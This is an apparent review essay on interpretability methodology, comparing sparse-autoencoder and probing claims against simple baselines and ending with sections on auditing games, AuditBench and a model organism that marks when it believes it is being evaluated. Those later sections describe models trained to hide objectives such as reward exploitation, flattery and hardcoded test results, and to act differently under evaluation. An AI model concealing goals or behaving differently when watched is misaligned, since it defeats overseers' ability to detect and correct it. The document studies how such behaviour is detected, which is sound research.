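Averaging across facts can hide a mismatch between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers where edits work best. Suppose tracing points to layer 3 for one fact and layer 9 for another, while edits work best at layer 6 for both. The average traced layer is 6, the same as the best layer to edit, but tracing gives the wrong layer for each fact.

Meng and colleagues had everything they needed for the fact-by-fact comparison, and the main extra work would have been repeating each edit at several layers. The comparison's result does not count against ROME as an editing method. Tracing may also correctly identify which activations carry a fact while the model runs, since that is a different question from which weights can be edited to override the fact.

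### Neurons that changed meaning with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the common practice of naming a neuron after a theme shared by the sentences that activate it most. They applied this method to the same BERT neurons on several text datasets. A neuron often had a clear theme in one dataset and a different, equally clear theme in another. Directions that combine many neurons showed the same effect.

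Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on song titles, 9 on battles and 8 on recipes. In an encyclopedia with all three, the ten sentences that activate it most are all song titles. In a collection of history books they are all battles, and in a cookbook they are all recipes. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would find a clear pattern and have no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrowness of ordinary text collections and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

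We can't measure a delay in this case, because they were criticizing a habit rather than a particular paper. But their warning was slow to have an effect. More than two years later, Cunningham and colleagues still had GPT-4 describe each latent from five of the fragments that activated it most strongly, all from one source of web text.

### How long the SAE checks took

The table lists the SAE cases and the number of months between the first public version of each claim and the first public version of its check. In the last row's auditing game, teams of researchers tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model.

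| Claim or impression | Check that qualified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| High automated interpretability scores are a sign of learned concepts | SAEs trained on random networks (Heap and colleagues) | 16 |
| SAE probes beat ordinary probes on texts about biological weapons | A probe that learns which tokens to read (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 4 |
| SAE latents are a good way to steer a model | Prompting and fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | 8 |
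| SHIFT's success at removing gender bias needs an interpretability method | Deleting gendered words from the text | 12 |
| SCR measures how good an SAE is | Repeated runs, checkpoints and artificial data (Chanin) | 18 |
| High benchmark scores require learned directions | SAEs with frozen random parts (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | 11 |
| Only SAEs expose certain dataset flaws | An ordinary probe run over general text (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 0 |
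| Finding a model's hidden objective needs an SAE | Searching the training data by meaning (Marks and his coauthors) | 0 |

In the last two rows, the researchers ran the check themselves before publishing. When another group ran it, or the same group ran it later, the delay was usually about a year, which is long enough for other groups to build on the result.

Some relevant results existed earlier but went unnoticed. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one researcher recalled that his group had compared simple directions in 2023 and found that linear probes classify well but steer badly, while the difference in means does well at both. The result appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and he regretted not publishing it separately. AxBench reported much the same pattern in 2025.

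### Ranking the habits

Six checks would have shown that most of these claims were overstated. The order below reflects a judgement of how much each check would have caught relative to the effort it takes, and a different set of cases might change that order.

| Habit | Extra effort | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A random control | Minutes for an untrained probe; another SAE training run for a random network | The high floor under CCS, the automated interpretability scores, part of the benchmark scores |
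| 2. A second dataset | One more pass of text through the model | CCS, the BERT neurons, the "living room" latent that failed in French |
| 3. A prompt | Minutes to hours | The steering claims |
| 4. A tuned linear probe | Minutes to fit, days to tune well | The early wins for SAE probes, the dataset flaws |
| 5. Randomly drawn examples | None, if people read the same number | Labels based only on a latent's strongest examples |
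| 6. Several seeds | Multiplies the compute | The split between CCS seeds, the noise in SCR and TPP |

Random controls come first because they apply to almost any method and would have caught problems in both probing and SAE research. A second dataset is nearly as valuable, especially if it contains a deliberate distraction. Ordinary new data might not have exposed the problem with CCS, since Burns and colleagues tested their probes on other datasets and the probes transferred well. The banana test was more revealing because it included a specific wrong answer for the method to find.

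Comparing against a tuned linear probe exposed more overstated SAE claims than comparing against a prompt, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* found that the probe comparison takes longer to do properly. Running several seeds comes last on the list mainly because retraining SAEs takes a lot of compute. It should move up the list for small probes, which take almost no compute to retrain.

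Researchers should start with the check most relevant to their claim, whatever its rank. That means comparing against a probe if the claim is about detection, or against prompting if it is about control.

### Claims that none of these would have caught

Causal tracing would probably have passed all six checks. Even a random control might have supported it, because edits at the traced layers work better on average than edits at randomly chosen layers. The mistake was to infer from an activation's importance that its location was the right place to edit, and only testing that inference one fact at a time could expose it.

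SCR is another such case. Running it with several seeds would have revealed its noise, but not that a perfect dictionary can score lower than a flawed one. Chanin needed artificial data with known features to show that. The gender-removal result also needed a check from outside the list, since deleting words is neither a prompt nor a probe. That check was easy to run, but somebody had to think about that particular task to come up with it.

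CCS raises a harder problem because Burns and colleagues hoped it would eventually reveal what a model knows in cases where people can't judge the answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to also represent the beliefs of many other people and characters, and those beliefs would be just as consistent as the model's own. A second dataset can separate Alice's opinion from the truth only when the researcher knows the truth. On questions that nobody can answer, researchers couldn't use any of the six habits to tell whether a probe had found Alice's opinion or the truth.

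### Whether the same checks would have killed good work

These cases are all known failures, so they make the checks look better than they are. A fair assessment would also count the sound results that the same checks would have flagged, but nobody seems to have collected those. If, hypothetically, 30 of 100 claims are overstated, and a check flags 80% of the overstated claims and 20% of the sound ones, it flags 24 overstated claims and 14 sound ones. More than a third of the flagged claims would then be sound.

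Some examples suggest that required baselines can lead people to reject useful methods. In 2025, steering vectors lost badly to prompting on AxBench. A rule that a steering method must beat prompting would have discouraged further work on them, yet a year later Heyman and Vandeputte beat prompting on that benchmark with activation steering. The Matryoshka SAE would have failed a test based on reconstruction error, but its low absorption has held up. A reviewer who required CCS to match a probe trained with labels would have rejected it for falling short of a method that had more information.

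In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a random one, and their automated scores differed between the two. Heap and colleagues found that the gap narrowed in larger models. The original check was sound, but later work needed to repeat it at its own scale.

All this favours requiring researchers to report the comparison without requiring them to beat the baseline. The PCA result in the CCS paper shows that reporting alone isn't quite enough. Burns and colleagues published the number, and readers could have drawn a more cautious conclusion from it as soon as the paper came out. It would have helped if the researchers had written down in advance what a tie with PCA would mean for the claim about consistency.

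### Who has adopted such rules

Heap and colleagues call for "routine randomized baselines" whenever researchers score SAEs, and Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods claimed to find knowledge. Researchers don't have to follow either recommendation. When Google DeepMind turned away from basic SAE research in 2025, it also favored tasks with measurable success. A commenter on the DeepMind post recommends trying strong baselines on every new project and getting excited only when interpretability helps with a problem that those baselines can't easily solve. The commenter adds that methods with no access to a model's internals have often been good enough.

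Conference rules have mostly not covered these checks. The checklist that NeurIPS has required in recent years, up to at least 2025, covers limitations, experimental details, error bars and computing resources. The question about error bars encourages authors to use several seeds, but no item requires a strong baseline or a random control, and authors may answer "no" to an item if they explain why. It is unclear whether any major venue requires such a baseline or control as of October 2026. In practice, individual reviewers seem to decide whether to ask for one, and they may not know which simple method to request.

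Some recent papers include such comparisons anyway. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted unwanted traits, such as overconfidence, in a small share of a model's training data and tried four ways to stop the model from learning them. Two methods used the model's internals. One steered its activations during training, and the other subtracted a score for the trait from the reward. Of the two simpler methods, one added a prompt during training that asked for the trait, so that the model would attribute the trait to the prompt and not learn it as a general habit. The other removed the tokens that expressed the trait. All four methods generally reduced the traits. Removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits, but prompting was competitive with the methods based on internals, which makes it a serious alternative to them.

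Interpretability papers still vary in which baselines they include. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting but not fine-tuning, and several SAE papers from 2026 compare new dictionaries only with older ones. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers now include a strong simple baseline.

### What the rules would cost

The most obvious drawback of these checks is the time they take. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of each model, so a paper that copied their full design would need five times the training compute. Using one random network at one layer would take much less compute and would still expose a score that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Early exploratory work probably shouldn't have to do even that. A researcher who has just noticed an odd latent can describe it without claiming that it is useful, and the comparison can wait until somebody makes that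 claim.

A rule requiring baselines could also lead authors to include weak ones just to satisfy it. Authors know their own method well and have little reason to spend a week improving a competing one. The early SAE probing result on biological weapons, for example, used a weak baseline. Reviewers could ask how many settings the authors tried for each method, which is easy to report and would show if they tried only one for the baseline. Shared code for standard baselines would help more, because authors could then run a version that someone else had already tuned.

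If every paper has to report the same few tests, researchers will start to design methods that do well on them, even where a test, like SCR, doesn't reward the right thing. Another reason to put random controls first is that they are harder to exploit in this way. A change that raises a method's score without finding real structure will often raise the control's score too.

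## What the benchmarks do not measure

Most of these tests start from a concept that somebody has already named. The 113 probing datasets come with labels, AxBench supplies a list of concepts to steer toward, and the erasure tests remove a model's information about gender or dangerous biology. A method could do badly on all of these tests and still be the best way to find concepts that nobody thought to label, or to explain how a model reaches its answers. Defenders of SAEs make both claims about them, and researchers have begun to test these claims.

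### Finding concepts that nobody has labeled

In *Position*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues separate tasks by whether the concept is the input or the output. Researchers supply the concept when they detect, steer or unlearn it, but they have to find it when they ask what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar concept such as surprise, because a researcher may not know that surprise predicts clicks. The large negative results all concern supplied concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are much better suited to discovery, because an SAE's dictionary lists thousands of candidate concepts that a researcher can filter.

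They add that an inaccurate latent can still be useful for discovery. For example, a latent for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still give a researcher the idea that surprise is linked to clicks. The researcher could then label every headline for surprise directly and check the link without the latent.

This check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design is biased toward concepts organized in a particular way, and reports that different designs recover different concepts. So the lack of a latent for a concept in one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

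The main evidence for discovery comes from an earlier paper by the same five researchers. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
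2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave only 20 of them.
3. Show GPT-4o texts that activate each remaining latent strongly and weakly, and ask which concept separates them.
4. Have a language model label new texts for each concept, and test whether the concepts still predict the outcome.

A theorem in the paper links the latent to its description. Let $S$ be the gap between the average outcome for texts that have a property and for those that don't, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Then

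$$S_{\text{description}} \geq S_{\text{latent}} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(q_{\text{description}},\, q_{\text{latent}})}$$

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the texts on which the latent fires, and each $q$ is the share of texts without the property. Suppose a latent fires on 5% of headlines, and those headlines win 64% of their click tests while the others win 49%. Then $S_{\text{latent}}$ is 0.15. If precision and recall are both 0.95, $\delta$ is about 0.05 and the described concept has a gap of at least 0.10. If both are 0.80, $\delta$ is 0.21 and the theorem no longer guarantees a gap. The significant concepts in the headline data had gaps of 0.09 to 0.26, so the theorem would help only if descriptions were very accurate. The test on new texts is therefore better evidence.

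On that test, 45 of the SAE's 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress were statistically significant. Two other methods reached 24 and 23, and HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labeled examples and asks it for hypotheses, reached 20. All 15 significant hypotheses about headlines also added to the findings of an earlier study that used a language model. On the speeches, the SAE method cost $1.29 and HypoGeniC cost $11.02.

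The HypoGeniC baseline could have been stronger, because it generated its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o that described the latents. Counting significant hypotheses also favors a method that produces many distinct ones. When Movva and colleagues measured how well all 20 hypotheses together predicted the outcome, their method's lead was smaller (an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.65 on headlines), and HypoGeniC was slightly ahead on restaurant reviews.

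### Asking a language model to read the data

A simpler baseline for discovery is to give a language model the texts and ask what stands out. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared this with using an SAE to describe how two sets of texts differ. They passed each text through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of the SAE's 65,536 latents fired, and looked for latents that fired in more texts from one set than the other. Using the SAE, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

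The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those of the language model baselines, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. The token count leaves out the compute that the company Goodfire used to train the SAE. In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the correlations, while a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

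Two months later, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested an improved baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model listed the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the pipeline then grouped similar differences and summarized each group. The resulting hypotheses predicted differences on new prompts about as well as the SAE's, and described them more abstractly. For example, the baseline identified that a new version of Gemini used more tables, while the SAE's hypothesis described pipe and hyphen characters. In another pair of models, only the baseline identified that one gave far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

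Part of the disagreement comes from the score. Jiang and colleagues ranked methods by how much more often a behavior appears in one set than in the other. If a difference shows up on a share $f$ of prompts and points to the right model with accuracy $a$, that score is $f(2a - 1)$. A difference that appears on 4% of prompts and is always right therefore scores 0.04, the same as one that appears on every prompt and is right 52% of the time. One model that Kempf and colleagues tested had learned to give harmful advice. The hypothesis describing this behavior was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so it would have scored 0.034. The score undervalues rare behaviors, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

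Neither method detected that a third model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever affected that model's answers to these prompts. Both methods used only the text of the answers. The SAE ran on a separate model that processed this text, so the experiment doesn't show whether an SAE on the third model's own activations would have detected the assumption.

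The case for SAEs is therefore stronger for discovery than for detection or steering, but so far they have mostly been shown to lower cost and widen coverage, not to produce findings that a language model couldn't reach. How much this matters depends on the goal. Marks guessed in his replies to the DeepMind post that only about 35% of the value of interpretability comes from finding problems that nobody anticipated.

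### Predicting an answer and explaining it

A probe can match an SAE's accuracy and still reveal nothing about how the model computes its answer. Suppose a model approves loans using only the applicant's postcode, but its activations also contain the applicant's income. Income and postcode are correlated, so a probe for income predicts the decisions fairly well. Explaining the decisions by income would still be wrong, and accuracy on ordinary applications would not reveal the mistake.

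Researchers can test whether an explanation does more than predict a model's decisions by changing the activations, provided the explanation includes a prediction, made in advance, of what the change will do. For example, suppose the explanation is that a decision depends on the applicant's income. If a researcher swaps in another applicant's income and the decision stays the same, but swapping the postcode reverses it, the explanation has failed.

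*Position* describes a case from Anthropic's 2025 work on the "biology" of language models. A model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". An SAE latent for "rabbit" was already active when the first line finished, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme rather than found it at the end of the second line. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. A probe trained to predict the last word could have supported the same conclusion, but somebody would have had to suspect planning before training it.

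RAVEL and MIB test whether a method can locate a variable that researchers have already chosen, such as the carry in an addition. They don't test whether it can identify the right variable in the first place, or reveal that the model uses an unexpected mechanism. A fuller test would give two teams the same unexplained behavior, have each predict the effects of several interventions, and count the correct predictions. One team could use only prompting, since a person can form an explanation from a model's answers alone.

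Some researchers wanted to go beyond explaining single behaviors and list everything a model represents, accurately enough to rule out dangerous concepts. No downstream task measures how close a dictionary is to that. Marks argues that waiting for an exhaustive list is a mistake, because if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial interpretability should already be useful. On that view, downstream tasks are a fair test today. Someone who thinks the benefits arrive only when the list is nearly complete has less reason to give up after a failed benchmark, but has no obvious way to tell whether SAEs are getting closer.

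### How much of a dictionary the tests reach

The study of 113 datasets used at most 128 latents for each probe, and often 16. With 16 latents per dataset, the probes together could use at most 1,808 (1.4%) of the 131,000 latents in a medium-sized dictionary. The quality of the other latents would not affect the score.

A small sample of concepts can be representative if it is random, but researchers choose benchmark concepts because labeled data exist for them, so professions, sentiment and news topics recur. Automated interpretability avoids this by sampling latents instead of concepts, but its scores provide little evidence that the latents are useful. AxBench comes closer to a random sample of useful concepts because its concepts come from descriptions of latents, although many of those descriptions were poor.

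The range of models tested is even narrower. Most of the SAEBench results come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the main probing studies used a model with 9 billion parameters. Prompting's lead in steering was larger on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma than on the 2-billion-parameter version, and the gap in automated scores between trained and random networks shrank in larger models. Rankings of SAE designs from a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold for the much larger models of 2026. Outsiders can't check this on most leading models because developers don't release the weights. Controls such as a random network or a tuned probe are still as informative on a large model as on a small one, though a random network takes more compute.

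The standard benchmarks mostly use short passages, but newer models write long chains of reasoning and use tools. AxBench, for example, limits each answer to 128 tokens. A method that works well at the end of a short prompt may not work several thousand tokens into a model's reasoning.

### Auditing games

Some researchers have built tests closer to the tasks they want interpretability for. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. The model's trainers had taught it not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. Searching the training data by meaning had worked well without an SAE, so Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized.

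Four teams are too few to measure a success rate. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts runs from about 19% to 99%. The organizers also can't repeat the game with the same players, who now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests. For each behavior, they trained two versions on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the two versions in each pair against confessing, using a different method for each. The stronger method, KTO, also penalized answers that revealed the behavior.

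The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess matched. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
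| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with KTO training, these tools lowered the rate by nearly 4 percentage points.

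SAEs helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, whose latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But with each of two tools that had a helper, the agent found the bias 15 times. Another model cheated at programming by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE revealed latents for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool produces the right evidence but the investigator doesn't draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same SAE.

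The SAE may also have lacked the latents an auditor needs most. It was a Goodfire SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, like the one Jiang and colleagues used. They found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, and suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many latents related to harmful content.

AuditBench would benefit from a control for lucky guesses, since flattery, for instance, is a natural guess for almost any chatbot. Running the agent on the original Llama and comparing its ten guesses with each of the 14 behaviors would show how often plausible guesses match by chance.

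### A model that marks when it thinks it is being tested

AuditBench tests for hidden behaviors that belong to the whole model. It does not measure properties that vary from one prompt to the next, such as whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. Researchers usually measure this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Without being asked, Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 11.0% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%.

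Interpretability is an obvious way to detect silent recognition of a test from a model's activations, but scoring a detector requires knowing when the model recognized a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that provides this information. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning.

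Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. The detectors were ten linear probes, 22 scores from the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into likely words), and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). All of them came from the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC just before the model starts reasoning, where all three kinds of method did best. The last column gives the result for a direction that they also used for steering.

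| Prompts | Best probe | Best Jacobian Lens score | Best activation oracle score | Steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.443 |

None of the methods worked on all four sets, and the table overstates their performance because it shows the best of several versions. The BBH results mean little because the prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any method in the table.

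The result also limits what we can conclude from the success of linear probes elsewhere. Probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly when researchers had thousands of labeled examples. They did much worse here, where researchers had to use substitute labels, such as remarks about tests in the original model's reasoning. An auditor looking for silent awareness in a real model would also have to use substitute labels.

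The steering direction strongly affected the behavior but was a poor detector. Adding it raised the share of answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. But as a detector it was no better than chance on three of the four sets in the table. A high steering score would therefore not have shown that the direction was a good detector, nor would a low detection score have ruled out a strong effect on the behavior.

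The significance of the failures depends on whether the symbol tracks the model's recognition that it is being evaluated. Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the symbol from 99.7% of answers to 0.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which suggests that the symbol doesn't respond to exam format alone. But telling the model that it was in deployment left the rate at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues reply that a deployed model can still be evaluated. The symbol also appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions and seldom on harmful requests, even though the original model often suspected that those requests were tests. A working detector of suspicion about harmful requests would therefore score badly against this label.

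### Planted behaviors and natural ones

A planted behavior gives researchers a known answer, but planting it may leave traces that a natural behavior wouldn't. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, and their own results also suggest that planting leaves traces. Raw text completion is well suited to recovering training documents, and with a helper it found the behavior in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest models, which had learned from documents. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent discovered this by having the model write the user's next message, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Neither method would necessarily work on a behavior that arose gradually from ordinary training.

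Planted behaviors can also be harder to find than natural ones, because trainers taught the models not to confess them. On models trained on conversations and with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, versus 51.3% for the easiest group. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on those harder models. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a problem its developers didn't intend. A tool that works only on the easiest group is probably detecting signs of the planting.

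Agents in games with planted answers also get no credit for finding real problems that nobody planted. The original Llama had its own quirks, and an agent that correctly reported one would still fail. A natural test would use a problem that developers discovered in a model after releasing it. A team that didn't know about the problem would examine the earlier version to see whether they could find it.

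### When a score becomes a target

Any of these tests could lose its value once researchers optimize for it, and limited evidence from interpretability suggests this can happen. Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't do a full set of agent runs for every design decision, so they tuned their tools on 12 of the models with a score that took less compute. It judged whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behavior. The SAE tool went through several rounds of filtering based on this score, but then hardly helped the agent. Improving the score did not make the agent use the information.

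A commenter raised a similar worry about the automated interpretability score. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had penalized latents that fired very often, since such latents are hard to describe. The commenter objected that some of them might be part of real multidimensional features. Splitting them into rarer latents would then raise the score while moving the SAE away from what the model represents. One of the team replied that something like this was "pretty plausible" and that they would have investigated further if they had been continuing with SAEs.

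The model that writes § is a clearer example, though the score there comes from reading a model's reasoning, not from an interpretability method. Training against remarks about evaluation reduced how often the model mentioned that someone might be testing it, from 14.0% to 0.5% of HarmBench prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model noted that a prompt looked like a test question 20% of the time, down from 43%, but it wrote § in 99.9% of its answers. Anyone who relied on the written remarks would have concluded that the model had become much less aware of tests.

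The practical way to protect auditing benchmarks is to keep some answers secret. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data so that others could build on them, but this also lets developers tune tools to those 14 behaviors. A separate group could train new models with undisclosed behaviors each year and replace them once the answers were public. That would cost more than reusing a fixed set, but a tool's score would depend on finding behaviors its developers had not seen.
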